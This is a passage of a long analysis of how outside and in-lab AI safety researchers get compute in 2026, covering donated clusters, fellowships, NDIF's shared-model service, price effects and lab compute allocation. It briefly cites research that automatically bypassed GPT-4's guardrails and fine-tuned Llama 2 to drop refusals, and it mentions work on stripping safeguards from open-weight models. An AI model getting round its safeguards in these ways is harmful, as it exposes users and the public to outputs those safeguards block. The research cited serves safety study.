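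Most safety researchers don't need that gap to close. One percent of Isambard-AI's time is about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for about 95 projects of 5,000 hours each. Each server has about 864 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold an open-weight model with 200 billion parameters. Part of that memory is slower than GPU memory, but a researcher could still study emergent misalignment in such a model without renting eight H100s.

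## What do donated credits and philanthropic clusters give safety researchers?

Public computing programs seldom reserve time for AI safety, so several charities and companies run their own programs for safety researchers. By late 2026, most of these offered cash, credits or access to a company's models. Free GPU time was harder to find. The best-known philanthropic cluster had lost two thirds of its chips, but a small federally funded service let researchers experiment on the internals of very large open-weight models.

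### Which programs still operate?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, lends GPU time to safety researchers. According to the center's *Compute Cluster*, its cluster had 256 A100 GPUs in September 2025 and accepted new outside users only if they held a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. By November 2026, the center gave the size as 80 A100s. Running all year, 80 A100s would supply about 700,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.2 million for 256.

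That is still enough for 140 projects of 5,000 hours each, but newcomers can hardly get in. According to *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the Center for AI Safety is turning applicants away for now because its limited capacity goes mainly to professors. Students can join through a professor who already has access. The page still lists 256 chips, so parts of it may be out of date. The cluster's past users include professors at 14 universities. One paper it supported showed how to bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails automatically. Another reported that fine-tuning Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars made the model refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

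The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives much larger awards of £50,000 to £1 million, plus cloud and model credits for some projects (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The institute received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. Amazon offered up to £5 million of the cloud credits, which would be up to about £83,000 per project if all 60 shared them equally.

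Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that a second round would follow later in the year. The institute has since closed applications and thinks a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Foresight Institute's call for "local compute" closed on October 31, 2026. It is for individuals, nonprofits and companies that want to build and run their own small clusters, particularly with designs that others could copy at home. Foresight suggests that owners could sell idle time to help pay for the hardware. The top grant is $100,000, which would buy four data-center chips at the $22,000 per GPU that Harvard expects to pay, so most of these clusters will probably use cheaper cards. Foresight also runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, where its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space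 and compute, with priority for people who will work at a hub in person.

Companies have their own programs:

- Anthropic's safety fellowship comes with roughly $60,000 of compute for four months, besides a weekly stipend, according to Granted, a grant-finding service. At October's H100 price of $2.73 an hour, that equals about 22,000 GPU-hours, more than any of the interpretability or fine-tuning projects described earlier used.
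- OpenAI's Safety Fellowship takes outside researchers, engineers and practitioners from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*.
- Google gives credits for its Gemini models through an academic program.
- Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on open-weight models, such as safeguards that survive further training.

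| Program | Who can apply | Typical award | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Mainly professors | GPU time | Running, closed to new applicants |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator | Free experiments on hosted models | Open |
| Alignment Project | Researchers in many fields and countries | £50,000–£1 million | Closed |
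| Foresight local compute | Individuals and organizations | $30,000–$100,000 | Reviewing applications |
| Anthropic fellowship | Individuals | About $60,000 of compute, plus stipend | Recruited in 2026 |
| OpenAI fellowship | Individuals | Place in a program of almost five months | Under way |
| Thinking Machines credits | Safety researchers using open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits | Launched in August |

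Few of these programs publish how many people they serve or how long applicants wait. Foresight expects applications to take about three months. The wait for a fellowship depends mostly on when applications open. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that most fellowships run once or twice a year with short application windows, and that many winter cohorts had already closed by October. Someone who has an idea in November might not get compute from a fellowship until the following summer.

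### How many researchers can share one model

Interpretability researchers often study weak models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. Better open-weight models were available for much of that time, but the reviewers suspected that the cost and engineering work of running them put researchers off.

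The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) removes much of that work. Northeastern University built it with a $9 million grant from the NSF, and it runs on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. NDIF keeps a model loaded in GPU memory and lets many people experiment on it at once:

1. The researcher writes an experiment on their own computer using NNsight, a free programming library. In one example, the experiment gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the", sets three numbers in its 17th layer to 10, and records the output. That small change turns the model's answer into its opposite.
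2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment yet. It turns the instructions into an "intervention graph", which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them and the activations to replace.
3. NNsight sends this graph to NDIF. The researcher needs only an outline of the model, without its parameters.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. A very large model is split across several GPUs, each of which receives the whole graph but handles only its own part of the model.
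5. The model processes the text and makes the requested changes along the way. These affect only that researcher's run, and the stored parameters stay as they were.
6. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to save.

The graph can't contain loops. A researcher can use an early layer's activations to change a later layer, but not the reverse, because the early layer has already run by the time the later one does.

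Restricting users to such graphs makes sharing safe. Garçon, an earlier internal system at Anthropic, let researchers run any code on a model. One person's code could have interfered with another's, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. With 16-bit parameters, ten copies of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 1,400 gigabytes, while one shared copy takes up 140, plus some working memory for each user.

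### Why sharing lowers the cost

A researcher who rents a server also pays for the time spent loading the model, reading results and fixing code. For short experiments, this time can cost far more than the computing. On a server with H100s, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B but only a third of a second to run a typical experiment on 32 sentences. Loading time grows almost in proportion to model size.

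Renting eight H200s for an eight-hour day at Massed Compute's October price of $3.62 per chip-hour would cost a researcher $232. If they run 200 experiments of five seconds each, the chips are in use for only 17 minutes and each experiment costs $1.16. If enough people share the server to keep it busy half the time, each experiment accounts for ten seconds of server time, which costs 8 cents.

These savings come from filling idle time, so they are small for jobs that already keep the chips busy, such as training a large sparse autoencoder. Sending experiments over the internet also adds a short delay. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the delay was about the same for every size, and NDIF was faster than an ordinary cluster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model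 across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when researchers changed activations, because Petals has to send those activations to the researcher and back.

NDIF is small. Its *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. The H200s could supply about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 60 to 70 projects the size of the transcoder study, which used 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours.

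Memory is another limit. According to ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU*, each H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the server's eight have 1,128. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs at least 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the server can't hold both at once. NDIF labels these two models "warm" and two smaller Llama models "hot", which presumably means the smaller ones stay loaded and the larger ones load on request. Someone who needs a warm model may have to wait for other people to finish.

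It's hard to tell how many people use NDIF. It counts over 110 published papers and 1,200 members in its online community, but some of the papers used NNsight on other machines, and members may not be active users. NDIF's *The Fabric* opens the service to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator once they create an account. Researchers without either can still use NNsight, but they have to find their own GPUs.

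NDIF doesn't host closed models such as Claude or GPT. Its developers think labs could offer the same kind of access without giving away their models' parameters.

### What happens to a gift when prices rise?

The effect of rising compute prices on a gift depends on whether the donor gives dollars, hours or machines. The table shows what each kind of gift, worth $10,000 at the one-year H100 price in October 2025, provided in April 2026, after that price had risen 41%.

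| Gift | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of GPU credits | 5,900 hours | 4,200 hours |
| 5,900 GPU-hours | 5,900 hours | 5,900 hours |
| A share in an owned machine that supplies 5,900 hours a year | 5,900 hours a year | 5,900 hours a year until the machine wears out |

A researcher can spend cloud credits only with the company that issued them, often at its list price. In July 2026 Google listed an H100 at about $11.06 an hour, so $50,000 of credits would have bought about 4,500 hours. The same amount in cash would have bought over 18,000 hours at Massed Compute in October. Because a researcher can spend cash with any provider, a cash grant can be worth several times as much as credits of the same face value.

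Model prices were falling in 2026, so credits for using a lab's models could gain value while GPU credits lost it. An evaluator with Gemini credits may have been better off by the end of the year. How much someone can do with a free subscription depends instead on the lab's usage limits.

Grants of hours protect researchers best if the exchange rate between chips stays fixed. Delta charges three A100-hours for one H200-hour. In October, Massed Compute's H200 price was about 2.7 times its A100 price, so Delta's rate was close to the market's. In late November, EconoTimes put the H200 at $6.88, five times Massed Compute's October price for an A100. Those prices come from different sources, but if the gap is close to that large, researchers with time on Delta have a strong reason to use it on H200s. They would have to queue, though, because Delta has only eight H200 servers, and one of them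 apparently belongs to NDIF.

Even a cash grant can lose buying power before it arrives. The one-year H100 price rose from $1.78 an hour in January 2026 to $2.40 in April. An applicant who wrote a budget in January and received the money three months later could afford 26% fewer hours than planned. Foresight usually pays its grants in one lump sum, so recipients can buy hardware or prepay for compute immediately. If a grant pays in installments, further price increases can reduce how much compute the later payments buy.

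### Have donors given less since chips became scarce?

Most of the companies' own programs have grown. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, lists the gifts it receives in *Financial Transparency*. They include $35,000 of credits from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 of credits from Google in November 2025, and research credits of unstated value from Thinking Machines that same month. In March 2026, when H100s were almost impossible to rent, OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent Codex worth an estimated $120,000. Thinking Machines launched its safety grants that August, OpenAI's fellowship began in September, and by early November Anthropic was offering a paid residency for established technical leaders.

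However, each company appears only once in MATS's list, so growth in the total doesn't mean a recipient can count on the same donor again.

Gifts of GPU time have fared worse. The Center for AI Safety's cluster shrank, and three large cloud providers had paused their donations to NAIRR by January 2026. This contrast is fairly consistent with the donor route if companies would rather give away access to their own products than chips they could rent out.

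But the cluster's decline probably has other causes. There seems to be no public information on why the cluster was cut or whether the center owns or rents the chips. If it rents them on a fixed budget, the price would have had to rise 3.2-fold to shrink the cluster from 256 chips to 80. H100 contract prices rose by only 41% in the six months to April 2026, and A100s were still available for under $1.40 an hour in October. The center had also restricted new users by September 2025, before H100 contract prices began to rise. Lost funding or an expired contract would explain the cut better than higher prices alone.

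The price of chips is also an unlikely reason for the Alignment Project to skip a round in 2026, since it mainly gives money.

Model credits cost a lab much less than their face value when it has spare chips. At the 80% margin that Dwarkesh Patel estimates for Anthropic's leading model, $100 of credits uses about $20 of compute. If paying customers are waiting for the same chips, the lab gives up $100 in sales, so scarcity could make donated credits five times as expensive to the lab.

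Even so, the sums are tiny for the largest companies. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and at that rate it spends $120,000 in about 76 seconds, so canceling its gift to MATS would free almost no chips. A charity or a small cloud company has much more reason to reconsider its gifts when GPU rental prices rise. Voltage Park, for example, promised NAIRR a million H100-hours, which is a large gift for a neocloud.

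### Philanthropists may get richer as compute gets more expensive

Many philanthropists who fund AI safety have money in AI companies. If lab revenues push up compute prices, they may also push up the value of those holdings, so grants could grow along with prices.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, with a $36 million grant. Stan estimated the next wave of such giving at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic did so that November. If 1% of that money went to compute for safety research, it could rent about 16,700 H100s for a year at October's price, three times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. But donors may give much less, or give it years later, so the prospect doesn't help a researcher whose grant runs out this winter.

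The same link could hurt safety research if AI companies lost most of their value. Chen (2026) suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, and asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely leading labs were to lose around 80% of their revenue or valuation within two years. One commenter said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that the commenter's own guess would have been higher.

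Compute would probably become cheaper in such a crash, because the labs would bid for less of it. Lost funding would then reduce researchers' GPU-hours less than their salaries. If a group's funding and compute prices both fell by half, it could buy as many hours as before but employ only half as many people. Another of Chen's commenters thought the loss of funding might matter less after a crash anyway.

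### Do gifts from labs threaten researchers' independence?

A researcher who relies on a lab for compute may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the lab, and may choose questions that its tools can answer. Access to ChatGPT and Codex helps people write code and test how models behave, but it doesn't let them examine activations. Foresight Institute argues that independent researchers need to evaluate AI systems and pursue questions that labs have no plans to study. It warns that researchers who use other people's machines may expose their data, or lose access if a cloud company or government finds a better use for the chips.

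MATS seems to depend little on the labs' money. OpenAI's gift in March 2026 was worth about 0.6% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS received during 2025. About 96% of that cash came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If one donor can influence what MATS does, it is more likely to be Coefficient Giving than OpenAI.

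But researchers can't always buy access. MATS could easily afford $120,000 of subscriptions if OpenAI was willing to sell them. An evaluator whose work requires one lab's closed model can't do that work if the lab refuses access. The risk is therefore greatest for gifts of early or special access, even when their dollar value is small.

Neither OpenAI nor MATS seems to have publicly answered this concern about the March gift. MATS discloses its donors and has published conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies. These measures make undue influence easier to spot, but they can't reveal whether a researcher quietly dropped a project that was awkward for a donor.

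The Alignment Project puts more distance between donors and researchers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of its £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also take part. A government institute runs the program, and outside experts and a moderation board assess the proposals. A grantee who criticizes one company therefore doesn't depend on that company alone for the next grant.

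Thinking Machines chooses its own grantees, but some of the work it invites could reflect badly on its products. It wants researchers to estimate the worst harm that open-weight models can do after release, and to study how easily attackers can remove their safeguards. The company released two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, shortly before it announced the grants. The list of topics is weaker evidence of its grantees' independence than whether the company renews the credits of someone who finds that Inkling is dangerous.

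## What happens to safety research inside the labs when compute earns more?

While a chip runs a safety experiment, it can't serve customers or train a stronger model, so the experiment's opportunity cost rises with what customers pay. By Dylan Patel's figures, an hour on an Nvidia GB300 costs a lab about $2.40 to $3.60, and Anthropic at its peak earned about $11.90 from it. A safety experiment that uses 1,000 GB300 hours costs around $3,000 to run and could cost $11,900 in lost sales.

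The lab loses those sales only if customers are waiting and it can't get another chip. Both conditions often hold at Anthropic. In its October 2026 filing to go public, quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), the company states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. It also buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, long before the machines start running. It can sometimes add chips quickly, as it did by renting from SpaceX, but at a higher price. Cash is a smaller obstacle, since the company has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

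Safety researchers at Anthropic may have to compete for chips with capability researchers, who build stronger models, even more than with customers. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy so that it can keep the rest for research. If so, the company values the extra research more than the sales it gives up. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

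### How the labs divide their chips

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. It plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A manager can therefore move chips from safety research to serving customers without any purchase or sale that would appear in the accounts.

The accounts do show roughly how much goes to customers. The table combines Gan's reading of the accounts with the Epoch AI estimates Gan cites.

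| Lab and period | Use | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Research and development | About 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Everything except paying customers | At least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | At least 73% |

Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, even though revenue was growing very fast. This doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the internal route, in which customers steadily take compute away from research. But both figures are upper limits, so the true share could have risen, and the remaining spending covers free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. At OpenAI, research's share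 of compute fell between 2024 and 2025.

None of these figures separates safety from other research. The best public figure that does is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI took about 12%.

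Safety research at Anthropic still gets a lot of compute, even at 6% of the research and development total. If research and development took between half and three quarters of the company's compute, safety got 3 to 4.5% of all of it. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so safety's share would be about $170–250 million. At October's H100 price, that would rent roughly 60 to 90 million GPU-hours, five to eight times what Isambard-AI can supply in a quarter. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter and Anthropic doesn't pay small renters' prices.

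According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't measure its total safety effort. A safety team might spend most of its budget on salaries. That could change as AI takes over more of the research, because a team that uses Claude to do research needs chips to run Claude as well as its experiments. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% in August.

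OpenAI's leaders have said that the company gives up work because it is short of compute. The investor Tunguz (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, on the "very tough trades" the company was making over things it was not pursuing. Her remark is good evidence that compute was scarce inside OpenAI, but it doesn't identify which projects lost out, so it doesn't show whether safety teams bore more or less than their share of the cuts.

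### What the labs don't disclose

One week's figure can't show a trend. To test whether customer demand takes compute away from safety research inside a lab, we would need to know how many GPU-hours its safety teams got each month and whether that number dropped when demand jumped. It would also help to know how often managers turned down safety teams' requests for compute. No frontier lab appears to publish any of this. Outsiders have tried other measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), for example, counts safety publications, but the compute behind each one may range from a few GPU-hours to a few million.

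Even a monthly series would depend on what the lab calls safety. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% relies on best-effort labels, and much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Monitoring is also hard to classify. Anthropic's systems checked over a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A lab could count the chips that do this as safety compute or as part of running agents. If it counts them as safety, that share could rise because the lab runs more agents, even if its interpretability team gets no more compute.

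Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems, and expects them to monitor measures like these. The public may not see all the results. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic might well object to publishing a detailed breakdown of research compute for the same reason.

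### Pledges to reserve compute for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had already secured, to be used over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

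H100 rental prices were falling at the time, so a lab's safety team can run short of chips even while chips are getting cheaper for everybody else. A shortage inside a lab in 2026 therefore wouldn't by itself show that prices caused it.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, 20% of its original compute is 5% of its total after one year and about 0.3% after three. A pledge of a fixed percentage of each year's compute would have grown with the company.

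Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it is a share of chips, not of spending. Budgets also cover salaries, so a lab could spend a third of its research money on safety while using much less than a third of its chips for it.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside compute for safety research or address whether that compute should come from customers or capability research.

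*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed proposal for reserving a minimum share of lab compute for safety research. The US government would require labs to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for building stronger models. The safety minimum would start near 5% and rise only once the rule was working. A lab could meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

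A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so AI Futures Project would require labs to publish the results and code from their safety compute, which mostly avoids the need to tell them apart. A lab that secretly used that compute to improve its models would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals. However, a lab wouldn't want to publish its best methods, so it might run its safety experiments on outdated ones. Auditors could allow some redactions, but the group is unsure which.

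A 25% minimum would require Anthropic to increase its safety compute more than fivefold, from perhaps 3–4.5% of its total. The extra compute would have to come mainly from capability research, because the same rule would also greatly increase the share for customers.

### Could dearer compute make AI safer?

The internal route treats a loss of safety compute as bad for safety. In a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, that isn't always so. Several developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each buys compute and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. If a developer puts *P* units of compute into performance and *S* units into safety, then

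*p* = *B* × *P*ᵝ

*s* = *A* × *S*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

Here *p* is the system's performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the research is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

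θ > α/β

To see why, suppose the price rises and every developer halves both kinds of compute. Less safety research lowers *s* by a factor of 2 to the power α. But the system is also less capable and so easier to make safe, which raises *s* by a factor of 2 to the power θβ. The second effect is larger when θβ exceeds α, which is the same condition. If α and β are both one half, the two effects cancel at θ = 1. At θ = 2, halving the compute raises the odds of safety by 41%, and at θ = 0.5 it lowers them by 16%.

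Even when higher compute prices make the world safer, they do so because the labs build weaker systems, and the labs still do less safety research than before. So someone could accept that prices had squeezed out safety research and still welcome the price rise.

It is unknown whether the condition holds in reality. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves steadily with compute on certain benchmarks, but they don't estimate θ. They found the rule by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so it is a pattern in their results that hasn't been proved mathematically. The model includes compute but not staff, and it doesn't let developers enter or leave the race.

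The bigger problem for our question is that the price of compute rises by itself in this model, whereas in 2026 it rose at least partly because labs were earning more. Jensen and colleagues fix the prize for winning at 1, so a developer's decisions depend on the price of compute relative to the prize. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while the one-year H100 price rose by about a third. If revenue is a fair guide to the prize, compute became about 60% cheaper relative to what a lab could win. The model's rule then works in reverse for the leading labs, so if θ is high, they respond to the boom by building more capable systems faster than they can make them safe.

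If the prize grows but the lab's loss from a disaster does not, that loss becomes smaller relative to the prize, which gives the lab another reason to take risks.

The results also change if developers pay different prices, as they do in practice. SpaceX, for example, charges Google more than twice as much per GPU-hour as it charges Anthropic, though for different chips. In the model, a developer whose compute is vastly cheaper than everyone else's can win easily and spend heavily on safety. A modest discount can make safety worse, because rivals may cut corners on it to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the model, suggests that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are probably much better.

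### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

Gan considers a lab that already has its chips and asks which other use it should cut to free some for safety. The baseline assigns 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. These shares are assumptions, though the 5% is close to what Anthropic's figures imply.

The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any level of capability by more than a year.

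If a lab takes the chips from serving customers, stronger models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes them from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have more time before models reach each dangerous level of capability. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

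Which choice is better for customers depends on how many of the freed chips they can use after the takeoff period. In the baseline, the threshold is 63.5% of all compute. If customers could use more than that, finishing on time is valuable to them, so they should give up chips now. If they could use less, a delay hurts them little, so capability research should give up chips instead. In one of the two main cases, customers can use 95% of compute afterward, so they should give up chips. In the other, they can use only 45%, so capability research should.

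The 63.5% line applies when customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period. If the chips come only from customers, that sacrifice raises safety from a constant 5% of compute to a constant 14.8%. Nearly tripling the share increases what safety researchers learn each month by only about 36%, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share.

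The threshold moves a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research has 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research has 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute, not to its square root | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% |
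| Customers lose up to 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra service loses value to customers much faster | 239.9% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute no matter how many chips customers could use later. The size of the research share matters because taking one percentage point from a large share slows research less than taking it from a small one. How customers value service also matters. If their first few chips are worth far more to them than later ones, their loss grows quickly as chips are taken away.

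Under the model, extra compute for safety should come from capability research if research uses more than about 64% of compute, and from customers if it uses less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work, not from customers, who already can't get all the compute they want. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

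Gan also calculates that moving chips from customers to safety early in the takeoff period would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This result follows from assumed risks and is not a forecast. The 75% comes from an example by AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 40%. If the initial risk is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The funding threshold is 63.5% in both cases, so readers who reject the risk figures can still use the threshold.

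The model describes what a regulator should require. Its lab doesn't try to make money and compute has no price, so the model can't be used to predict what a real lab does when customers offer more. In the baseline, the best policy is to take chips from customers if they could use nearly all of them later. A lab that cares about sales has the opposite incentive, because customers who want that many chips also bring in the most revenue.

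### A smaller share of a larger total

Higher revenue also pays for more chips. Anthropic quadrupled its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure in the year to mid-2026, and Forlini reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. If safety research got only 3% of the full amount, it would still get about $17 billion.

Suppose a lab has 1 million H100-equivalents, about what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and uses 4% of them, or 40,000, for safety. Then suppose its revenue grows and it expands to 4 million. If safety's share falls to 2%, the safety teams have 80,000, twice as many as before. They lose chips only if the share falls below 1%.

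That comparison is with the past, but the boom's effect depends on what the safety teams would have had if revenue had grown more slowly. Suppose the lab would then have expanded to only 1.5 million and kept safety's share at 4%. The teams would have had 60,000, so the boom has left them with 20,000 more. If the lab would instead have reached 3 million at the same share, they would have had 120,000, so the boom has left them with 40,000 fewer. Only the lab could make a good guess at which case is closer to the truth.

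OpenAI's figures suggest the first effect can be strong. Research and development fell from about 75% to about 50% of its compute spending between 2024 and 2025. If its total compute grew fourfold, the rate Epoch AI estimates, research compute still grew about 2.7-fold. Compute for safety research may have grown faster or slower than research compute as a whole.

Whether a larger total makes up for a smaller share depends on how much safety work stronger models require. If capability research in the example keeps half of the lab's chips, its compute grows fourfold while safety compute doubles. With α and β at one half in the formula from Jensen and colleagues, the odds of safety then rise if θ is below 0.5 and fall if it is above. At θ = 1, they fall by 29%.

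In Gan's stricter baseline, what safety researchers learn each month depends only on their share of the lab's compute. Quadrupling the lab's chips without changing that share adds nothing, and halving the share does harm however many chips the lab has. In an alternative version, some of the learning grows with the number of chips, and the assumed risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 59% even with no change in the shares. An interpretability project on a model of fixed size fits the alternative better, since extra chips help whatever the rest of the lab is doing. Testing each new, larger model before release is closer to the baseline, because the work grows with the models.

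In both models, only the labs do safety research, so neither includes the harm a price rise could do to university and nonprofit researchers who rent chips. A simple way to add them to the model by Jensen and colleagues is to let *A*, the productivity of safety research, depend on methods that outsiders develop and labs adopt. In the earlier case with θ = 2, a higher compute price halved the labs' chips and raised the odds of safety by 41%. If the same price rise cut outside work enough to lower *A* by 29%, that gain would disappear.

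## Which remedies would keep researchers supplied?

If funders gave outside safety researchers the use of 5,000 H100s for a year, an illustrative number, they would have 43.8 million GPU-hours, enough for almost 8,800 projects of 5,000 hours each. Those chips would be 0.03% of the about 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's main estimate, or 0.04% if only 12 million were operating.

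A purchase that small would hardly move the world price. Suppose renters would use only 1% fewer chips if the price rose 10%. Researchers who took 0.03% of the chips would then raise the price by 0.3%, or less than a cent on October's $2.73 an hour.

The world has enough chips for safety research, and the obstacles are budgets and terms of sale. Renting 5,000 H100s at October's price would cost about $120 million a year. That is a lot for a charity, but OpenAI planned to spend as much on compute every 21 hours in 2026. Most capacity is also sold in advance. BCG puts the vacancy rate in data centers at 1% and says customers have already committed to about 92% of new capacity that hasn't been built yet, so a researcher who wins a grant and wants to start next month has to choose from what is left.

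A purchase that is tiny relative to the world's supply can still raise prices on a single marketplace. Basu estimates that cryptocurrency miners pushed up prices on vast.ai by taking only about 740 machines. A charity that tried to rent 5,000 chips on a similar site would squeeze out other small renters, including academics.

The table compares six remedies using April's one-year contract price of $2.40 an hour, October's rental price, and the $22,000 per GPU that Harvard expects to pay.

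| Remedy | Cost of supplying 5,000 H100s | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cash grants | $120 million a year | Sellers still refuse small orders |
| Buying chips | $110 million, then about $20 million a year | Machines sit idle, or rents fall |
| Shared long contracts | $105 million a year, committed in advance | Members leave before the contract ends |
| Compute futures | About $0.4 million a year in fees, on top of rent | They supply no chips |
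| Reserved time on public machines | Little new money, but 91% of Isambard-AI's hours | Other fields lose time |
| Required access to labs' compute | 0.5% of what Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025 | The lab controls the service |

### Larger cash grants

A researcher with cash can buy compute from the cheapest seller, or hire an assistant if that would help more. A large funder could also afford to cover the price rise. The one-year H100 price rose by $0.70 an hour between October 2025 and April 2026, so covering the increase for 5,000 chips would cost about $31 million a year.

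Funders could promise hours of compute instead of dollars. A grant of 10,000 H100-hours would have cost $26,000 at on-demand prices in October 2025 and $35,300 at the median advertised rate a year later. The funder would carry the risk of a price rise, but unlike a two-person research group, it can spread that risk over many grants. It would have to choose its price measure carefully because price indexes disagree. Paying researchers' actual bills, up to a limit, would avoid that problem.

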